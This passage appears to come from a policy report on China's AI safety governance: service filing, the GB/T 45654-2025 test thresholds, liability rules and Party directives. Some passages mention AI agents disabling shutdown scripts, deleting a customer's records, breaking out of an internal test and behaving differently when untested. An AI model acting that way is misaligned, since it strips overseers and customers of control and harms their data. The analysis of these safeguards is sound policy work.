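In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer compared China's Framework with the voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January 2023. They expected China to turn guidance into binding rules much faster because, they argued, Chinese officials see standards as a light, flexible tool that experts and companies can write together and revise often, and that may spare the country heavier regulation.

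Whether the prediction has come true depends largely on whether the labelling standard counts as a result of the Framework. If it does, China moved very fast, because the standard took effect less than a year after version 1.0. Excluding that standard, the Framework produced no new mandatory standard in the 27 months to December 2026. The nearest candidate, the agent standard, is due more than three years after version 1.0.

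The comparison also understates how American law uses voluntary guidance. Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024 but later postponed, offers companies a legal defence if they follow NIST's framework. A Texas law in force since January 2026 contains a similar defence. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how their safety frameworks incorporate national standards, which could include NIST's framework. These laws reward or publicise the use of guidance without making it compulsory, much as a Chinese tender or filing test can do for a recommended standard. At the federal level, NIST's framework remains voluntary for private companies almost four years after its release.

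China has clearly been faster at producing drafts. TC260 took ten days to start on a grading standard and ten months to publish one, and the Standardization Administration has set a deadline for mandatory rules on agents. The United States has no federal equivalent of the standard or the deadline. The evidence that China has been faster at producing binding results is much weaker, which fits Geopolitechs' view that Chinese AI policymaking has entered a calmer phase after earlier enthusiasm.

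Sheehan and Singer set no deadline for their forecast, and a year is a short time in which to judge it. If the agent standard appears on schedule and requires working shutdown controls, China will have turned a central part of the Framework's advice on loss of control into law about 27 months after version 2.0. If the final text covers only permissions, tools and data leaks, the forecast will have been right about ordinary security risks but wrong about frontier risks.

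## Filing and security assessment of generative AI services

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first assess the chatbot's safety and file it with the CAC. Officials judge the chatbot against GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard. The company cannot lawfully launch without satisfying them, so in practice it has little choice but to follow the standard.

Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers of generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms.

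### Which services have to file

The Interim Measures do not define "public opinion properties". A 2018 rule on security assessments uses the phrase for forums, chat rooms, live streams and other services that let people air opinions or that can mobilise them to act. A chatbot that anyone can ask about the news fits this description fairly easily, and the CAC seems to apply the phrase to most public AI services.

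Under Article 2, the Measures do not apply to universities, companies and other bodies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank could therefore give its employees an unfiled model to draft loan reports, and the developer that sold it the model would not need to file either. The developer would probably need to file if a shopping app also bought access to the model and let its customers chat with it, because Article 22 counts companies that supply AI through a programming interface as providers.

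The shopping app would have a lighter duty. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), an app that directly calls a filed model registers with its local cyberspace office and does not need its own national filing.

Foreign services are not exempt. If one breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take technical measures, such as blocking it.

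The Interim Measures do not mention publishing a model's weights. They regulate services, so a developer could arguably release its weights for download before its own chatbot had completed the filing. This gap is significant because many leading Chinese developers release open models.

### From self-assessment to the public list

Suppose a company in Beijing has trained a new model and wants to launch a chat app. The usual procedure has five steps:

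1. The company tests the model and its training data, or hires an outside agency to do so, and writes an assessment report.
2. It sends the report to the provincial-level cyberspace office, usually with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Officials put questions to the model through a test account or interface that the company supplies.
4. The local office passes the application to the national CAC, which reviews it again.
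5. The CAC adds the service to its published list, and the company displays the model's name and filing number in the app.

Most of this procedure developed through practice. Article 17 refers only to a security assessment and to the filing of algorithms under 2022 rules, which let companies file up to ten working days after launch. The CAC's notices concern a filing for the whole service, which companies complete before launch. Officials do have a general power to inspect, and Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms and to give technical help.

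In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had 216 filed models by then, more than anywhere else in the country. Officials gave these figures at a press conference promoting Beijing's digital economy. The average presumably covers only companies that succeeded, and a company that has to retrain its model may wait much longer.

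By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025. The CAC therefore added about 50 services a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from about 37 a month in 2025. These figures suggest that filing is a routine step for most applicants.

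Filing can still delay a launch. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones and other devices, came out in the United States in October 2024, but the CAC did not announce its registration for iPhones in China until July 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China*). The filing does not explain the whole 21-month delay, because Apple also needed Chinese partners, Baidu and Alibaba (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*).

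The CAC's notices list the services that succeed. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision on a service and do not require officials to give reasons for refusing one. For algorithm filings, the 2022 rules give officials 30 working days and require them to explain why they have turned down incomplete papers. A company that hears nothing about its chatbot cannot treat silence as consent, and for a start-up running out of money, silence may have the same effect as a refusal. The company can ask the local office what is wrong, change the model and wait, while competitors already on the list sign up users.

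Regulators also act against products that are already available. According to the law-firm digest *人工智能月刊*, the CAC said in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products. Some of these may have been unfiled services, though the campaign also removed more than six million pieces of illegal content.

### How a voluntary text became the test

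Article 17 does not set a pass mark for the security assessment. TC260 set one in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). This is a committee technical document, so it has the same legal rank as the Framework.

TC260-003 gained practical force because TC260 tied it to the filing. Under Chapter 4, filing companies are to assess themselves by the methods in Chapter 9 and submit the report. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, described the document as a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17. In the introduction to its translation, CSET described the document as a set of processes that Chinese AI companies "must adopt", although the document itself cannot compel them to do so.

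In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and, according to its introduction, supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. The standard ranks higher than its predecessor, but its force still comes from the CAC's control over who may launch a service.

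TC260-003 let applicants depart from a requirement if they explained why and proved that their own measure was equally safe. But they had to record the item as "does not conform", and an official would then decide whether the explanation was good enough, so most companies would find it easier to follow the text.

TC260-003 also made individuals answerable for the result. If a company assessed itself, its legal representative had to sign the report along with the people responsible for the safety assessment and for its legality. GB/T 45654-2025 has no such rule.

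Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and Ant Group, which face the security test themselves, helped draft both versions of it, and DeepSeek joined them for the second. The drafters dropped two requirements from the 2024 text: that services built on another company's model use a filed model, and that companies assess their chip supply chains. They added regular checks for hidden backdoors in models and rules for AI that runs on phones and other devices. The filed-model requirement partly survives in practice, because the CAC still reserves the lighter registration route for apps that call filed models.

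### What a model has to score

Both versions use the same main thresholds:

| What the company checks | Minimum test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data | A random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
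| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. In the 2024 version, all the pass rates were firm requirements. In the 2025 version, the main text contains only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers, and the other figures are in an appendix of reference methods.

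Suppose the Beijing company runs a test batch and 930 of its model's 1,000 sampled answers (93%) are acceptable. The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and 12 of the 300 it should answer (4%), so the batch passes.

The company then makes the model more cautious and tests it again. This time 970 answers are acceptable, and the model refuses 297 of the questions it should refuse. But it also refuses 24 (8%) of the ordinary questions, so the second batch fails despite better scores on the other two tests. The company would have to retrain the model to answer more of the ordinary questions.

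The limit on refusals matters most for politics. The test questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model must discuss these subjects in a way the authorities accept, so a developer cannot pass the assessment by training it to decline anything about the Chinese state.

The 90% pass rate applies to the model's answers before filtering, so it is stricter than it looks. It is also an average across all the risks. If only 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 concerned harm to people's physical or mental health, a model could answer all 20 dangerously and its pass rate would fall by only one percentage point.

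Companies must keep testing after launch. They should update their question banks at least once a month and their lists of blocked keywords at least once a week. After an important model update, however, the standard calls only for a new in-house assessment. In its note on the 2025 standard, CSET considers it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry and how quickly companies release new models.

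### Weapons, deception and self-replication

TC260-003 warned about frontier risks. Chapter 4 told companies to be cautious about AI that might "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to pay attention to the possible use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. TC260 published the document about six months before the first version of the Framework.

The warning never became part of the test. Under Chapter 9, the assessment covered Chapters 5 to 8, so a company could pass without any evidence that it had considered the risks in Chapter 4. In the 2025 standard, the warning is gone. Neither version includes weapons or self-replication among its 31 risks:

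| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 per risk |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 per risk |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 per risk |
| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, health | 20 per risk |
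| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable medical information | 20 per risk |

The minimums add up to 850 questions on political content and discrimination, and 280 on everything else. The company can choose the remaining 870 or more.

The standard does not call for weapons questions, though a careful tester could fit some into these groups. A request for instructions to make sarin, for example, might count under terrorism or harm to health. Officials may also ask weapons questions in their own tests, which they do not publish. The standard's pass rate would be far too low for such questions, because a model that gave a correct nerve agent recipe in one of every ten attempts would be extremely dangerous.

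Deception and loss of control are even harder to fit into the assessment. The test covers the content of a model's answers, so an agent could pass with polite, lawful replies while exceeding its permissions or interfering with its shutdown script. The standard also requires companies to look for backdoors and watch for attacks by users, but those checks protect the model from outsiders and would probably reveal little about whether it behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

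The 2025 standard came out between versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the Framework. TC260 was giving loss of control more space in its guidance, but it removed the warning about that risk from the standard used to decide which services may launch. It may have thought that a general, untestable warning did not belong in a standard for consumer services. Even so, the removal weakens the idea that Framework advice moves steadily towards binding rules.

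### Human-like AI services

Separate rules for AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC and four other agencies issued them in April, after consulting on a draft in December 2025. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that the agencies narrowed the scope to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempted everyday tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants.

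Companies that run human-like AI services must also assess their safety. Under the December draft, a company had to do this when it launched or substantially changed a service, and when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The company would send the results to its provincial cyberspace office. The agencies softened several other parts of the draft before adopting it, so the final triggers may differ.

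A trigger based on user numbers suits the harm the agencies had in mind. A small model could make many lonely people dependent on it, while a much more capable model that writes code would not raise the same concern. The small model would fall below the EU and California computing thresholds.

The rules bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use a human-like service. If a user appears suicidal, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation, which would have been hard for companies with millions of users. Safety requirements also apply when a company upgrades or closes a service, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). An abrupt closure could distress people who have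 become attached to a companion.

The 133 new filings in the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 include one human-like service. Such services therefore go through the same filing system as ordinary chatbots, but with extra duties.

### Is the filing a licence?

In practice, the filing works much like a licence. A company applies, officials examine its service, and the company may launch it only once they are satisfied. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, calls the security assessment "a pivotal step" for products entering the market. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists the filings under "Authorisation, registration and licensing" in *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Apple's Tim Cook also spoke of approval in October, according to the headline of 于's China Daily article,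 *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

The CAC has good legal reasons not to call the filing a licence. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow ministry rules such as the Interim Measures to create licences. It also requires an agency to decide on a licence within 20 working days in most cases, which can be extended by ten, and to give written reasons for a refusal. Article 23 of the Measures mentions permits separately, as something that other laws may require, which suggests that the drafters did not regard the filing as one.

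A rejected company could plausibly argue in court that the filing is in effect a licence and therefore has no legal basis. Few are likely to try, because a company that sued the CAC would still need the CAC's cooperation for its next product.

Another objection is that the filing mainly controls speech and does not address the most dangerous uses of AI. In *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, Zou describes the Measures as aimed at public-facing services and particularly at the safety of their content. The rights group HRIC (2026) writes that political requirements are increasingly part of how developers design and operate AI systems in China. The question banks support both accounts.

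The filing duty does affect training, so the objection goes slightly too far if it denies this. A developer that hopes to serve the public has to filter its training data and record where the data came from, long before it applies. But it does not need permission to start a training run of any size, and it can run a finished model inside the company without filing it. A Chinese developer whose agents broke out of an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would not have breached the filing duty.

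Ethics review rules also address some of these issues. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions finalised measures requiring companies, universities and research institutes to have ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. But the developer's own committee normally does the first review, and it may be reluctant to stop an important project.

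The filing is therefore close to a licence to serve the public, but it does not restrict who can build a frontier model. The CAC could quickly use it to make some of the Framework's advice a condition of launch. For example, officials could test whether each applicant's model will help with biological weapons and refuse to list any that does, without a new statute. They would need a much stricter pass rate for those questions, and the test would still not cover models that companies keep for their own use.

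## AI safety duties in Chinese statutes and courts

China's Cybersecurity Law has contained an article on artificial intelligence since 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision but places no duty on developers. The amendment that added it also raised the law's highest fixed fines to 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million), for breaches of older duties that AI companies share with other network operators. Developers can also be sued, and a judge may consider a voluntary standard, or even the Framework, when deciding whether a company was careless.

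### The AI article

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the amendment on 28 October 2025. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the first paragraph of the new Article 20. Its only subject is "the state", which supports research on AI theory and algorithms, develops training data and computing power, improves ethical norms and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". In the second paragraph, the state supports the use of AI to improve cybersecurity.

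Article 20 doesn't require developers to check anything, so an official could not use it to punish a company for releasing a model without checking whether it would help with cyberattacks. The article is also in the law's chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which mostly describes what the government will do. The newsletter AI Safety in China therefore treats the article mainly as a policy signal.

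### The higher fines

The amendment raised the fines for breaching existing duties. Before 2026, an ordinary network operator that neglected its security duties could be fined at most 100,000 yuan, and a critical infrastructure operator at most 1 million yuan.

| Breach | Highest fine if the company refuses to correct it or causes harm | Highest fine in the worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting basic network security, such as preventing intrusions, keeping logs and reporting incidents | 500,000 yuan (1 million for the extra duties of critical infrastructure operators) | 10 million yuan |
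| Supplying network products or services with malicious programs, or failing to deal with their known security flaws | 500,000 yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Failing to stop or remove information that the law forbids | 2 million yuan | 10 million yuan |

The worst cases of the two kinds of security breach are those in which critical infrastructure loses its main functions or something comparably harmful happens. A large data leak can bring a fine of up to 2 million yuan. The top fine for forbidden information applies only when the impact or consequences are especially serious.

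If hackers stole a developer's model weights because its servers were poorly protected, regulators could fine the developer, as a network operator, for neglecting network security. Fining it would be much harder if its own model had disabled its shutdown script during a test. That is a serious safety failure, but it doesn't by itself show that the company neglected the security of its network.

Voluntary guidance can help a company meet these older duties. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to prepare emergency plans and report security incidents. In September 2025, TC260 issued a practice guide on emergency planning for AI. According to AI Safety in China, the guide covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, including tampering with a model, and sorts incidents into four levels of severity. It mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and does not mention loss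 of control. Ignoring the guide is not an offence, but a company that failed to report an attack on its model could break the Cybersecurity Law.

### Signal or foundation?

In the article that Cowhig translated, Zou Xuegeng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that Article 20 puts into statute an approach previously scattered across various regulations. This could matter for future rules, because a ministry needs grounds in higher law before it can add to companies' obligations.

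The CAC issued its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI without Article 20, citing the earlier version of the Cybersecurity Law. The new article would be more useful for subjects the older duties barely cover, such as testing whether a model deceives its evaluators. The CAC could argue that requiring such tests carries out the state's promise to strengthen risk assessment.

The CAC could probably base a testing rule on the broad phrase "risk monitoring and assessment", although a company could reasonably object that a promise by the state to supervise AI does not authorise a ministry to impose whatever duties it likes. Penalties would be a bigger problem, because Article 20 sets no fine and ministry rules cannot create fines above 200,000 yuan on their own. To threaten a developer with a fine of 10 million yuan, the CAC would have to link the developer's failure to comply to one of the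 breaches in the table. Otherwise, it would need a State Council regulation or a new statute.

So far, the amendment has worked as a signal. A ministry rule on model testing would be good evidence for Zou's reading. It might not be conclusive, because Chinese rules usually cite a law by its title without naming the article they rely on.

### Data, privacy and research ethics

AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls China's AI rules fragmented and weakly implemented. The other main laws that affect model safety illustrate the fragmentation, because they regulate data, personal information and research projects and so address a model's dangerous abilities only indirectly.

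| Law or rules | Frontier risk it can reach | What it misses | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021) | Theft of sensitive datasets and arguably of model weights | Dangerous abilities learned from lawful data | 10 million yuan, for breaches involving "core" state data |
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Models that leak private information or help someone track a person | Weapons, loss of control and most cyberattacks | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
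| Science and technology ethics review rules (2023), with AI measures added in 2026 | Highly autonomous systems used where safety or health is at risk | Dangers that appear only after a project has passed review | None in the 2023 rules |

The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, so it arguably covers model weights. Its strictest duties depend on how the authorities classify the data. If they classed a collection of pathogen research as "important data", the company holding it would have to assess the risks regularly and report the results. But a developer could train a model on published chemistry papers, comply with the law throughout, and end up with a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent.

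The largest fines are for misuse of personal information. Their 5% ceiling is higher than the 3% that the EU can impose on developers of general-purpose models under Article 101 of the AI Act, although the two laws deal with different dangers. In July 2022, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for breaching the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. The case concerned data handling rather than model safety.

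Ethics review can begin before a company builds anything, so it covers more of the research stage than the filing of AI services does. The 2023 ethics review rules require outside experts to re-examine certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. It is harder to tell whether this requirement covers a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know at the start how autonomous it will become or whether anyone will use it in a hospital or a power station. The rules were issued by notice, so they cannot create fines, and officials have to rely on another law to penalize violations.

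### How courts judge fault

A person harmed by an AI system can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, a 24-article opinion on how courts should handle AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a judicial policy document. It creates no new law and is not a formal judicial interpretation, but it has considerable authority with judges applying existing law.

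Under Article 3, a developer or provider is normally liable only if it was at fault. The person suing generally has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Judges should consider where the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how serious and widespread the risks were. They should also consider what the company did to prevent harm and what was technically possible.

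Other laws make some claims easier. When a company's handling of personal information causes harm, the Personal Information Protection Law presumes that the company was at fault unless it shows that it was careful. Makers of physical products such as self-driving cars can be liable for defects even if they were not at fault. Sun Haoliang (2026) explains in *规则转译* that using generative AI in a risky field such as medicine or finance raises the provider's duty of care, but the claimant must still prove fault.

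Zhao reports that the court chose this approach partly to avoid liability so heavy that it would discourage innovation in a young industry. In its annual report in March, the court had already said that judges understood the "margin for error" that innovation needs (Dang, 2026, *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care*).

Article 7 covers harmful statements that a model produces by itself. If a chatbot falsely said that a teacher had a criminal record, the teacher could send the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. A provider that failed to take timely measures, such as stopping the model from repeating the claim, would be liable for the resulting harm. Sun notes that the notice doesn't need a web address, because the statement exists only when the model generates it.

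The provider may sometimes have to act without a notice. Jiang Peishan (2026) reports in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* that the court's judicial committee, which reviewed the draft, did not rule out liability for companies that ignore obvious infringements. The committee pointed to Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes an online service jointly liable if it did nothing when it knew, or should have known, that a user was violating someone's rights.

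Claimants would often be unable to prove fault without the company's own records. Judges can collect evidence themselves, and if a company refuses without good reason to hand over data it controls, they can presume the other side's claim is true. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data, the training process and how the model works, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). A company that keeps poor safety records may therefore find it harder to defend itself.

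### Guidance as evidence of carelessness

Article 3 of the opinion does not mention recommended standards or the Framework. But a judge deciding whether a company took enough precautions needs something to compare them with, and courts have already used outside criteria.

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court decided a case about a website whose AI generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court found that the site had infringed copyright and failed in its duty of care. It relied partly on the Interim Measures, finding that the site had no complaints channel, did not warn users about the risks and did not clearly label its images. The Measures are a ministry rule and therefore binding, and the court used them to judge fault in a private dispute.

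The Hangzhou Internet Court came closer to using voluntary practice in the first Chinese case over an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised compensation if it was mistaken. The court rejected the user's claim, holding that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company and that the provider had not been at fault. The provider's duty included using technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable. Jiang mentions another hallucination case, about an invented criminal charge, that the provider lost.

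If judges look at common industry measures, a recommended standard can help either side. A claimant could show that a provider had not run the tests in GB/T 45654-2025, the standard used in filing AI services, and argue that a careful competitor would have run them. A provider that had passed the tests could offer the results as evidence of care. Neither argument would be decisive, because the provider might have used a different method that worked just as well, or passed tests that did not cover the harm in question.

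Because companies may not follow the Framework, it would be better evidence that a danger was foreseeable than of what the industry normally does. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages files for businesses. A customer orders the agent to stop, but it disables the shutdown script and deletes the customer's records. The customer could point out that version 3.0 describes models disabling shutdown scripts, and that TC260's draft practice guide recommends emergency shutdown controls. The developer would struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable, especially if it had helped TC260 draft its guidance.

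The company could reply that the Framework is only advice and does not specify how strong a shutdown control must be. If the company had tested the control carefully and the agent still got around it, a judge might well find no fault. No Chinese court is known to have treated a failure to follow the Framework as evidence of fault. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, a commentary on the opinion, Fang Jianzhong (2026) argues that the rules for identifying fault in AI cases still need to become more workable.

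Standards have a much more direct effect on physical products. Under the Product Quality Law, a product that fails to meet a national or industry safety standard is defective. A mandatory standard for driver-assistance systems takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026). If a car's failure to meet it caused a crash, the injured person could rely on the breach to prove a defect, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A person harmed by a chatbot generally cannot rely on a standard in this way.

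### What lawsuits cannot reach

Most lawsuits begin after someone has been harmed, but the opinion also allows people to seek an injunction against an ongoing or imminent violation of their personality rights, such as the spread of a sexual deepfake. The Civil Code counts life and health among these rights, so in principle someone could ask a court to stop a physical danger from AI. But the applicant would need evidence of an unlawful act against them, and outsiders rarely know what a model does during a company's internal tests.

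Weapons would be an even harder case. If terrorists used a model to make a nerve agent, the victims would have to show that the model's help contributed to the attack and that the developer had been careless. If they won, the damages could easily exceed the company's assets. The risk of such a lawsuit gives developers some reason to be careful, but it is a poor substitute for a duty to test the model before release.

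Criminal law may not fill this gap. The opinion calls for firm punishment of people who deliberately use AI to commit serious crimes, but tells courts to be cautious in handling innovative conduct in AI research and use. A developer whose agents unexpectedly broke out of a test would have a better chance of lenient treatment than someone who deliberately used agents to attack another company.

Under the opinion, a person who provides open-source code modules for free and publicly explains their functions and safety risks can avoid liability, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, defended this leniency in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), partly on the grounds that open-source developers cannot control what others later do with their work. That lack of control also makes dangerous open models hard to contain. The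 exemption appears in the opinion's section on intellectual property and refers to code modules, so a court might not extend it to model weights that helped someone carry out an attack.

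## What Communist Party documents on AI safety oblige

Communist Party decisions bind Party members, who include nearly all the people running China's ministries and large state-owned companies. They create no court-enforceable duties for private AI developers, and affect those developers only when officials turn them into rules, inspections or funding decisions. Since 2024, Party leaders have spoken about AI safety more often and in stronger terms, while telling the same officials to spread AI through the economy quickly.

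### How a Party decision reaches a company

The Party's constitution requires members to carry out its decisions and lower Party bodies to obey higher ones. A member who refuses risks penalties ranging from a warning to expulsion. Ministries have leading groups of Party members, so the Party's Central Committee can directly instruct the people who run them.

The CPC Central Committee's *Resolution on Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization*, adopted at its Third Plenum in July 2024, gives the clearest account of the procedure. Party committees at every level are responsible for carrying out central decisions. Each reform needs a responsible department and a timetable, and inspectors check the major ones. Officials who do badly can lose their posts. Every task in the resolution is due by 2029.

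Suppose the Central Committee wanted AI agents to have working shutdown controls. The CAC's leaders would put the task in their work plan and ask TC260 for a standard, and officials could then test for the controls when companies filed their services. A private company could not launch a service that lacked them. The Party's decision would have started the process, but the legal basis for blocking the launch would be the state's filing rules.

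The Party can exert authority over state-owned companies more easily than over private ones. It controls top appointments at the largest state-owned companies, and the resolution provides for discipline inspection teams at every centrally administered company. The founder of a private AI company may not be a Party member.

Party texts also influence budgets and careers. Sheehan (2026) writes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that people gain an advantage in regulatory fights and major grant applications if they can tie their project to the words of Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president. A laboratory seeking money for shutdown research could therefore benefit from a speech even if the speech doesn't require anyone to fund that research.

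Study sessions spread the message further. In May 2025, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) required all staff and students to read 12 items, including a recent speech by Xi on AI and his remarks at a tree-planting event. Researchers can learn from such a list what the leadership cares about, but it is little help in deciding whether an experiment is safe.

### What the texts say about AI safety

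The Third Plenum resolution covers almost every area of government, but its instruction on AI safety is only half a sentence, in which the Central Committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". This promise appears in a passage on public security, after items on workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety. Elsewhere, the resolution calls for better mechanisms for "developing and managing" generative AI and lists AI among the strategic industries the state should promote.

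Xi said more on 25 April 2025, when the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held a study session on AI. Xinhua's account, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has a paragraph on "unprecedented risks and challenges". Xi called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) describes this as one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in a high-level Chinese document up to that point. Xi did not mention any particular kind of model or accident.

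In October 2025, the Central Committee adopted its *Recommendations for Formulating the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2025), which set priorities for 2026 to 2030. The text is again brief on AI safety, calling for 加强人工智能治理 ("strengthening AI governance") through better laws, policies, norms for applications and ethical guidelines.

Xi used his strongest public language on AI safety in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control" and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically about AI. In January, he had used similar language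 about future technologies in general.

### What ministries did next

| Party text | Follow-up that cites the text or shares its wording | Follow-up linked only by timing or subject | Still missing a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum resolution, July 2024 | None known | Framework 1.0; TC260's standards plan; labelling rules | A law or regulator dedicated to AI safety |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | "AI Plus" opinion; Five-Year Plan | TC260's emergency guide; Framework 2.0; AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | A duty to test models for loss of control |
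| Recommendations, October 2025 | Five-Year Plan | AI ethics measures; rules on human-like services; project for a mandatory agent standard | Binding rules on AI-assisted weapons or models that deceive testers |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Framework 3.0 | CAC warnings about loss of control and biological risks; draft export controls | By early December 2026: compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities before release |

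The Five-Year Plan is the best-documented case of a Party text causing state action. According to the opening of the plan in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the drafters compiled it in line with the Central Committee's recommendations. It came out at the annual session of the National People's Congress in March 2026, about five months after the Party meeting.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that the plan calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and for managing risk throughout an AI system's life. The only concrete dangers the plan mentions are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. At the same session, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), promised faster work on a system for preventing and controlling AI safety risks, and the justice minister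 pledged to speed up research and legislation on AI. These are tasks for the government, so a developer could not break the law by ignoring them.

Shared wording is weaker evidence, because Party leaders also adopt phrases from experts. In July 2026, Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", a phrase that Sheehan thinks version 2.0 of the Framework had made prominent ten months earlier. Sheehan traces the phrase about keeping AI under human control to ethical norms that a science ministry expert committee published in 2021.

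The April 2025 session probably drew on experts too. ChinaTalk (2025) found that Xinhua's account of the session closely resembled documents circulated at a Paris summit that February by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment credits CnAISDA to years of work by influential advisers, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. If a ministry later used the same language, it might have been following Xi or the same experts Xi had heard.

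Some of the work had also begun before the leadership asked for it. The Third Plenum came two months before version 1.0 of the Framework, but TC260 presented that version as a way to implement Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that standards bodies already had detailed work plans at the time of the April 2025 session, so it was unclear whether Xi's remarks would speed them up.

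TC260's emergency guide of September 2025 fits Xi's call for emergency response. But even if TC260 wrote the guide because of that call, the instruction was loose enough for the committee to leave out loss of control.

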